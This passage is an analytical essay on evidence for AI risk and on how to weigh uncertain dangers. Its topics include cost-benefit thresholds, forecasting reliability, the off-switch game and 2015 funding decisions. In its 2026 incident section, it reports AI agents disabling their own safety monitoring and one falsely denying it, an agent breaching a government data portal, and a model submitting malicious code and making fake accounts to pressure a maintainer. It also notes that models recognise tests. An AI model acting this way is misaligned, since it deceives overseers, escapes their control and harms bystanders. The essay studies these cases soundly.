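It is weaker as a reason to relax. If an AI system with real email access sends a blackmail message, the victim is harmed even if the system was only playing a part. Contrived tests can also make models look too good as well as too bad. A model that recognises a trap may behave better in it than it would at work. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe having AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

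That finding also makes the verdict against situational awareness look dated. Summerfield and colleagues would reply that a model that recognises a test when asked about it may not act on that knowledge, and they would be right to want evidence that it does.

### What happened in 2026

When Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, nearly all the evidence of dangerous behaviour came from experiments. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 incidents of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). So misbehaving agents are no longer hypothetical. But we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many times the agents ran, and OpenAI could publish only the incidents it had noticed.

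In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach shows that an OpenAI agent could get past an Australian government system's defences in June, though not at what cost or how reliably, and that an affected government can go months without being told. It doesn't show that the agent could have done serious damage or breached a better-defended system.

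Two later cases are closer to loss of control. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be a "benign" excess of persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Nobody had told these agents to achieve a goal at all costs, as researchers did in some of the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, so these cases are better evidence of a propensity. They aren't evidence of a plan to escape control, because an agent that removes whatever stands between it and a finished task would behave the same way, and so might one that had misread its instructions.

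In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Summerfield and colleagues did their work, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

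Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this kind of control condition. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, the extra information should have made a difference, at least if the model believed it. The test therefore supports the claim that this model would sometimes attack a real bystander in pursuit of a task. It doesn't show how customers' copies behave, since those run with the safeguards on. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

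It also supports the warning about unsafe evidence. The test was connected to the real internet, which made it more realistic than most of the 19 studies but also allowed it to reach a stranger's project.

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. Outside investigations are rarer, though METR has published a brief one on how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Under Uuk and colleagues' scoring rule, incidents would score well on external validity, where the experiments scored badly. But many would score poorly on construct validity, because nobody set them up to tell deception from error. A replay like the institute's is valuable because it adds controls to a real incident.

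### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most realistic evidence on automated AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks inside Anthropic, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall uncertainty is wider, and METR would not be surprised by a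 true figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

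There are good reasons to treat the estimate with caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Anthropic's earlier scores may also have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. And Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust. Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and the result was higher than some specialists had predicted. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

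If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, and AI is speeding up only the methods. If methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of all progress, they must now advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, then

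speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)² = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9

Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day.

The squaring makes this estimate sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counts for two-thirds of the work of finding better methods, the power drops from 2 to 1.5 and the range becomes roughly 3 to 5. In July, METR (2026) started instead from the fact that Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code. Research doesn't speed up as much as coding, because researchers also have to read, think and wait for results. In the simplest version of METR's model, the overall speed-up is 8 to the power β, where β is the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. If that share was half, the speed-up is about 2.8. METR's calculation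 came several months before Cotra's, so it doesn't contradict hers, but it suggests that 10 may be too high.

Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The 2025 trial with programmers showed that self-reported speed-ups are poor evidence. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. The same month, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

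Even a tenfold speed-up wouldn't mean that AI does research without human help, because the researchers are still there. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. The claim is therefore false as a description of the present. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon, and METR found no bottleneck in computing or data that would stop progress from accelerating further.

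The claim is probably true of Anthropic within the next few years. The company has the money, the computing power and a system that already does much of the work, and METR looked for an obstacle without finding one. The date is much less certain. Extending the trend in Anthropic's own figures gives late 2027, as Benjamin Todd also finds in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. But the system does not yet choose what to work on, and METR's benchmarks leave out ill-defined tasks of that kind. The end of 2029 leaves more room for delays. The claim would look much weaker if the share of work done with light supervision stopped growing well short of 100%, or if people still had to choose all the projects two years from now.

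Faster research doesn't mean that today's models are catastrophically dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, even though those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

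## Weighing a possibility against the cost of acting

If Anthropic can automate its own research within a few years, the right response depends on what else could happen and on what we would give up by acting. People can do some of this weighing without probabilities, but they can do much more with even rough estimates.

### Looking for the opposite possibility

Suppose someone argues that nobody should let AI do AI research without human help, because doing so can lead to loss of control. Hansson has two tests for mere possibility arguments like this one.

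The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could also have a good result that is at least as plausible as the bad one, and at least as urgent to bring about as the bad one is to prevent. If so, the argument fails. Automated AI research, for instance, could lead to new medicines, so a halt could mean forgoing cures. The cures are probably more plausible than loss of control, but they are less urgent, at least if loss of control would be permanent, because people can still develop a delayed cure later (though not in time for everyone who needs it). So the possibility of cures doesn't defeat the argument for a halt, though it would defeat a similar argument about a smaller harm that people could repair, such as a year of buggy software.

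Automated research might also find ways to keep AI under control. Finding them is as urgent as preventing loss of control, so the remaining question is which outcome is more plausible. Anyone who wants a halt has to explain why the research would produce dangerous abilities faster than safeguards. Hansson adds that when the two outcomes are equally urgent, the test only cancels the argument for a halt. It doesn't show that the research should go ahead.

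The test of alternative causes is whether the bad result is just as possible without the action. If Anthropic stopped automating its research, OpenAI might continue, and people could lose control of AI anyway. The argument is therefore a weak reason for one company to stop alone. It is a better reason for a rule that binds every company, unless rivals the rule doesn't reach would do the same research.

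Optimistic arguments have to pass the test too. Nanotechnology might give us cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology, and Hansson says that without a credible outline of a solution, the prospect of cheap desalination doesn't favour either technology. Similarly, if specialised medical software could find the same cures as a general AI researcher, banning automated AI research would not mean losing them.

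### Five steps

In 2011 Hansson built the two tests into a longer procedure:

1. Look for possibilities that point in different directions. Automated AI research could lead to loss of control, but a halt could delay cures or hand the lead to a country that ignores it.
2. Check them scientifically. The evidence may make a possibility more specific or rule it out.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. Three warning signs are novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems.
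5. Imagine looking back on each choice from the future, and pick one that you could defend however things turned out.

Step 2 can justify dismissing a frightening possibility without proving it impossible. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* gives the example of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Science can't prove that the vaccine will never contribute to autism in anyone, but studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has found a plausible mechanism. It is equally possible that the vaccine protects against autism, so the bare possibility of harm is no reason to refuse it. We can't dismiss loss of control so easily, because there are plausible mechanisms for it and OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's monitoring.

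Automated AI research shows all the warning signs in step 4. Nothing like it has happened before, software crosses borders easily, and AI systems are already part of complex systems such as the economy.

Step 5 is to imagine looking back from 2040. If companies had halted for six months in 2026 and the danger had turned out to be imaginary, most people could defend the halt. A permanent halt would be harder to defend if people had since died of diseases that AI could have helped cure. Doing nothing would also be hard to defend if people had lost control of AI, given the incidents that companies had already published. This favours reversible steps, though two people could imagine the same future and disagree about what was defensible.

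Precautions can be hard to reverse, however. Hansson points out that many countries kept lifetime bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men long after better tests had made the bans unnecessary. He also complains that activists still describe genetic modification as a largely unknown danger. These are good reasons to write an end date or a condition for ending into any halt. But a halt can end when the evidence changes. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Seven months later, participants at a conference agreed that the dangers were manageable, and the work resumed with safeguards.

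### Which possibilities count

These steps depend on which possibilities people put on the list. *What's the worst case?*, by the philosopher Gregor Betz (2010), examines this problem in climate science, where researchers often can't give reliable probabilities but still want to say what could happen. It describes a dilemma between two standards, which his *Varieties of Possibility* (2009) calls modal inductivism and modal falsificationism. Modal inductivism counts something as possible only if someone has shown that it fits with what we know, while modal falsificationism counts everything as possible unless someone has ruled it out. The first leaves out real dangers that nobody has modeled yet, and the second lets in so much that nearly every choice has a catastrophe as its worst case.

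On the strict standard, the worst case for automated AI research would include agents that disable their monitoring, because that has happened. It arguably wouldn't include human extinction, because nobody has shown in detail how that would happen. On the loose standard, extinction counts, but a halt could also end in extinction, since nobody can rule out a plague that only more advanced AI could have stopped. Someone who weighs human extinction from AI against slower economic growth from a halt is applying the loose standard to AI and the strict one to the halt.

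*Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016) proposes a finer division than possible and impossible. It separates "verified" possibilities, which people have shown to be consistent with current knowledge, from "falsified" ones, which they have shown to be false. A third group contains possibilities that people have described but neither verified nor falsified, and extinction through automated research probably belongs there. Betz also wants decision-makers to allow for surprises that nobody has listed.

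This is more honest than a single list, but it makes decisions harder, as Betz recognises. A familiar rule for deciding without probabilities is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, but which option that is now depends on which groups of possibilities we count. Betz also considers Hansson's tests weak and preliminary, because a fuller comparison of the options will replace them. That seems right, though a preliminary test is still useful when people have heard only one side.

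*Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* argues for keeping probabilities where we can get them. It accepts that the possibility-only approach may sometimes be preferable, but argues that some climate models provide evidence about probabilities, so the choice should depend on the case. The same is true of AI. Trends and internal company data provide some evidence about the chance that a laboratory will automate its research by 2030, but much less about the chance that humanity would then die out.

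### When acting is worth the price

If we have even a rough probability, we can compare the cost of acting with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Acting is worth it if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that the danger is real, r is the share of the loss that the action would avert, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of acting. The figures below are all invented to show how the arithmetic works, with L set at $10 trillion.

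| Action | Cost (C) | Share of loss averted (r) | Saving if the danger is real (r × L) | Worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $10 million | 0.1% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| Monitoring | $300 million | 1% | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| A binding rule | $20 billion | 10% | $1 trillion | 2% |
| A ban | $5 trillion | 50% | $5 trillion | 100% |

Someone who puts the danger at 1% should therefore support the research and the monitoring but oppose the rule. The ban would break even only if the danger were certain.

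If L is much larger, say $1,000 trillion, the ban breaks even at a probability of 1%. But the rule's break-even probability also falls, to 0.02%, and anyone who wants the ban has to show that it is better than both the rule and doing nothing. The ban would avert another 40% of the loss for another $4.98 trillion, which is worth paying only if p is above about 1.25%.

People can easily put the wrong probability into the formula. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of automating its research by 2030, and automation would have a 5% chance of causing the loss if nobody acts. Then p is 60% × 5%, or 3%. Using 60% instead would make the loss seem twenty times as likely as it is.

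The cost of acting includes the benefits people forgo. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety policies. At that value, a ban that caused 500,000 deaths by delaying cures would cost $5 trillion, even if it did no other harm.

The share of the loss averted, r, may be the hardest number to estimate. A rule that companies can evade might avert nothing, and one that drives research to a less careful country could make the loss more likely. In that case r is negative, and no value of p would justify the rule.

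The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, so their thresholds should all be somewhat lower.

### Paying to find out

A rule that isn't worth adopting today can still be a good reason to pay for information. Suppose p is 1%. The rule would save an expected $10 billion and cost $20 billion, so it fails the test. Now suppose somebody could tell us for certain, and in time to act, whether the danger is real. If it isn't, we do without the rule and lose nothing. If it is, we adopt the rule and gain $980 billion, which is the $1 trillion it saves minus its cost. The expected value of knowing is

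1% × ($1 trillion − $20 billion) = $9.8 billion

Real tests make mistakes. A test that raises the alarm 80% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't would be worth just under $7 billion. If the false alarm rate rose to 50%, the test would be worth nothing. Information has value in this calculation only if it could change what we do, and even after an alarm the chance of danger would be only about 1.6%, below the 2% that the rule requires for action.

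Late information is worth less too. Perfect knowledge would be worth about $0.8 billion if it arrived when the rule could avert only 1% of the loss instead of 10%, and nothing if it arrived after the damage.

### What one economist would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) weighs this more carefully. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of their gross domestic product (GDP) by limiting economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the spending removed the whole risk, that would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year for 20 years.

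Spending probably wouldn't eliminate the risk, so Jones builds a model that allows for this. In his central case, there is a one-off 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only the welfare of people alive today. If society also cares about a future population as large as today's, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

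Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

To see why the answer can be nothing, multiply three numbers from the model: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the central case this gives roughly

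0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

and spending is worthwhile because the result is above 1. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and even the first dollar would cost more than it saved.

The argument's weak point is how effective the spending would be, since nobody has data on how much extinction risk a dollar removes. One per cent of US GDP is around $300 billion a year, and it isn't clear that anyone could usefully spend that much on AI safety today. So Jones makes a strong case that society should pay a lot for effective protection, but he doesn't show that such protection can be bought. He also assumes that companies will develop AI, so his figures don't support a ban.

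### Can anyone estimate p?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the probabilities in such calculations are mostly guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the many similar crashes in the past, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using a good physical theory and a record of small impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely from person to person.

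Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events, was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

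A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster is right about rare risks, because exaggerating them barely affects the forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. With a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

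They also argue, on political grounds, that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess reasonable people can reject doesn't provide it. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

Forecasters answer that words such as "negligible" are estimates too, only vaguer ones. Numbers also let people track how opinion changes as evidence comes in. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Some news articles from those weeks said that Russia would not invade. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks unusual events can't be forecast, but not to the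 complaint about very rare events, because people can't learn from repeated extinctions.

Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to decide using whatever rough probabilities they have. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned of danger before its fatal launch in 1986. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also an uncertain forecast.

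How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. With the invented figures and a loss of $10 trillion, research and monitoring are worth funding on both groups' median estimates. The binding rule is worthwhile only if the probability is at least 2%, so it is justified on the experts' median estimate but not on the superforecasters'. The critics are therefore right that a guess is a poor basis for a costly rule, but cheap measures can be justified even when estimates differ considerably.

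In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to make the guesses easier to examine. They point out that nobody can assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of. So they would have one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate each one's likelihood and cost. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. The underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements, but outsiders could see what they were judging. One danger is that a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely.

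### Small chances of enormous losses

A loss of $10 trillion is far too small to represent extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, and with that loss the invented ban would be worth it at a probability of only 0.0125%. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 30 times as high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gets a similar result from an economic model. Giving up a substantial share of consumption to remove the long-run risk of extinction was worth it even when that risk seemed almost negligible, especially if AI would bring fast growth and people cared a lot about the future.

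This way of weighing possibilities seems hard to trust, because if the loss can be as large as anyone likes, a person can justify almost any demand by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward is a reason to believe in God.

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) sets three conditions for acting on such a calculation. We should be confident of a minimum value for the probability and a maximum value for the loss, and we should look for other dangers that score as high or higher. The last condition matters because money spent on preventing one unlikely catastrophe can't be spent on preventing a pandemic, which may be much more likely.

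The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, replies that AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging because the probabilities aren't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. The loss doesn't have to be infinite either, since many lesser outcomes would be bad enough. Bengio thinks that with so much at stake, we should want very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. He connects this with the precautionary principle, which has stricter conditions when it becomes a legal rule. He also thinks it would be a mistake to wait until the danger is obvious, because laws and treaties take years to put in place.

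He accepts that slowing down could mean finding a cure for cancer "a bit later". Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so as a rough estimate, suppose that a slowdown delays a complete cure by one year and causes 10 million more deaths. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among eight billion people, so the slowdown saves lives overall if it removes more than a fortieth of that risk. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would have to remove about a third. The case for slowing down is therefore strong at Bengio's 5%, but at 0.38% it depends on how much safer a year's delay would make us.

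Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the 5% is only a guess, and that people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. Bengio agrees that expert polls alone aren't enough to decide policy. His better argument is that nobody knows how to make an AI system much smarter than people behave as intended, and that such a system could plausibly acquire dangerous goals in several ways. This makes a value of p near zero hard to defend, though it doesn't tell us what p is.

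### When the safety argument might be wrong

Experts sometimes do claim that a risk is close to zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

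One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often experts make serious mistakes. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. The explosion reached 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction involving one of the bomb's ingredients.

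Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A key part of the safety case was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time without destroying the stars. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. But the analysis took about 30 steps, and if each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

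The wider argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a serious danger.

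The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar worry about black holes. Its defenders had three arguments, each meant to work if the ones before it failed. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they were stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues approve of this layered approach but are less impressed by single tiny probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the black-hole analysis spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance that the analysis contains a mistake.

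Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Geneva collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of it destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it would be too bold to assume the chance was that low without a further argument.

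That seems too strict. Finding a flaw in an argument for safety isn't the same as finding evidence of danger, and a disaster would still have required several unlikely things about physics to be true. The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth, though, as Tegmark and Bostrom would point out, nobody would have survived to observe a disaster.

Critics also worry that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This is much the same reasoning as Hansson's test of alternative causes.

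The correction matters most for people who say there is no risk. It hardly changes an estimate of 5%, but it can change Jensen Huang's estimate of a 0% chance that AI will end the world by 2030. Suppose there is a 10% chance that his reasons are wrong, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if they are. The risk is then 0.2%, which on the invented figures is enough to justify research but not monitoring. The same reasoning lowers the estimates of people who are certain of doom, because their arguments can also contain mistakes. If an AI company claims that its next model has only a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, it should offer several independent arguments, as the collider's defenders did. No single argument about a new AI system is reliable enough to support that claim.

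## Deciding on research and funding

Studying a danger is justified if nobody has ruled it out and the work could turn up something useful. Funding the study needs a stronger justification, because the money could be spent on something else. A private funder needs a reason to prefer this study to its other options, and a government needs a reason it can give to taxpayers, who have no choice about paying. The danger rarely has to be close, except when the work is detailed planning for one particular machine or an experiment that builds the dangerous ability.

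### Theory about machines nobody can build

Theorists can learn from studying physically impossible machines. The theoretical agent AIXI would need infinite computation, but work on related finite agents predicted that agents could take over their own reward signals. Theorists also don't need to know first that their subject is consistent, since finding a contradiction would itself be a research result.

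*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley, shows how much they can do with so little. A machine is considering an action, and a person can switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know what the action is worth to them, so call that value U. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is E[U], and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action only when U is above zero, waiting is worth

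E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting has an expected value of 7 because the person blocks the action if it is bad, so the machine does better by leaving the off switch alone. This advantage disappears if the machine is already certain what the person wants, and waiting can be worse than acting if the person often makes mistakes.

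Nobody had such a machine in 2016, and the argument didn't depend on having one. It also gives researchers a reason to check whether real systems are too sure of what people want. The OpenAI agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring behaved a bit as if they were, though nobody has shown that overconfidence was the cause.

Far more dangers are logically possible than theorists can study, so logical possibility can't settle which ones deserve their time. Theorists can choose better by asking whether a result would still hold if they were wrong about the details. The off-switch result, for example, doesn't depend on the machine's hardware or software, as long as the machine aims at what the person wants and is unsure what that is. By contrast, a theory of who should own nanofactories would be worth little if the factories turned out to work differently.

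### Two decisions from 2015

In 2015 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) looked into whether molecular manufacturing, which it called "atomically precise manufacturing", could cause a global catastrophe. It based this "shallow investigation" mainly on conversations with five people, including Eric Drexler and his critic Richard Jones.

The inquiry found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible even in principle. The people interviewed generally thought that some form of it was plausible, but some of them doubted particular parts. In the notes published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might manage it. (One of the two interviewers was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.)

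The main worry was weapons. Nanofactories could build more nanofactories, so a small group might mass-produce drones or centrifuges for enriching uranium. Grey goo seemed a more distant danger, partly because Drexler said somebody would have to design it on purpose. Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk".

Open Philanthropy then considered what it could fund, and every option had a drawback. It could try to bring scientists to a consensus on feasibility, but similar efforts had run into trouble. Policy research, on arms control for example, might be better left until scientists agreed. Jones thought that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, but Open Philanthropy wasn't sure that faster progress was desirable. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for reducing the risks, though people had already proposed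 such agendas for AI. The inquiry ended with a published write-up and a list of open questions, and molecular manufacturing never became one of Open Philanthropy's main causes.

That was probably the right decision, and it didn't depend on thinking the technology impossible. The people interviewed thought a sudden jump in dangerous abilities would be very unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless somebody ran a secret project. With that much warning, a funder loses little by waiting. Open Philanthropy sensibly listed the length of the warning among its open questions, since the nuclear chain reaction went from no known route to a working reactor in four years.

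AI was not a near-term danger in 2015 either, but research on its risks was funded. That January, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied. In July the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million, and Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million alongside Musk.

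Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, received a grant to study how machines could learn what people value. Other grants paid for work on AI systems that explain their decisions, on human control of weapons and on the economic effects of AI. About $49,000 went to AI Impacts, a small project that later surveyed AI researchers. One of its surveys produced the 5% median estimate of extinction-level harm that Bengio cites.

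AI got grants and molecular manufacturing didn't, though both risks were possible in the same sense. In 2015 nobody could build a nanofactory or an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, and experts disagreed about both. But researchers had AI projects ready to start, and could try some of their ideas on machine-learning systems already in use.

A private funder also has to compare the grant with its alternatives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its best programmes save a life for very roughly $5,000, so $7 million could have saved about 1,400 lives. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015, so the AI grants would save as many lives in expectation if they lowered the chance of human extinction by one in five million. Nearly any frightening story can pass such an easy test, so a funder has to ask who would do the work, what they would do with the first year's money, and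 how anyone could tell if it had failed.

Eleven years later, the judgement looks good. AI systems that get around human oversight, once a subject for theory papers, now appear in OpenAI's incident reports, and by the time they did, researchers had been able to describe the problem and train students. A field takes perhaps ten years to grow, so a funder who waits until a danger is three years away has waited too long.

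The 2015 grants didn't solve the problem, and their main benefit was probably an early start. Some of the projects assumed machines that reason from explicit goals, and much of that work is hard to apply to language models. The standard method of training models on people's preferences draws more on work at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017 than on the grant projects.

### Whether remote dangers crowd out present ones

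People who work on biased or unsafe AI already in use often say that this money and attention should have gone to them. This objection applies Nordmann's complaint about scarce ethical concern to budgets. It was weak in 2015, because the same round of grants also paid for work on weapons and explanations, and Musk probably wouldn't have given $10 million to study hiring software instead.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more. This is reassuring about the public, but the experiments didn't measure how legislators or journal editors divide their time.

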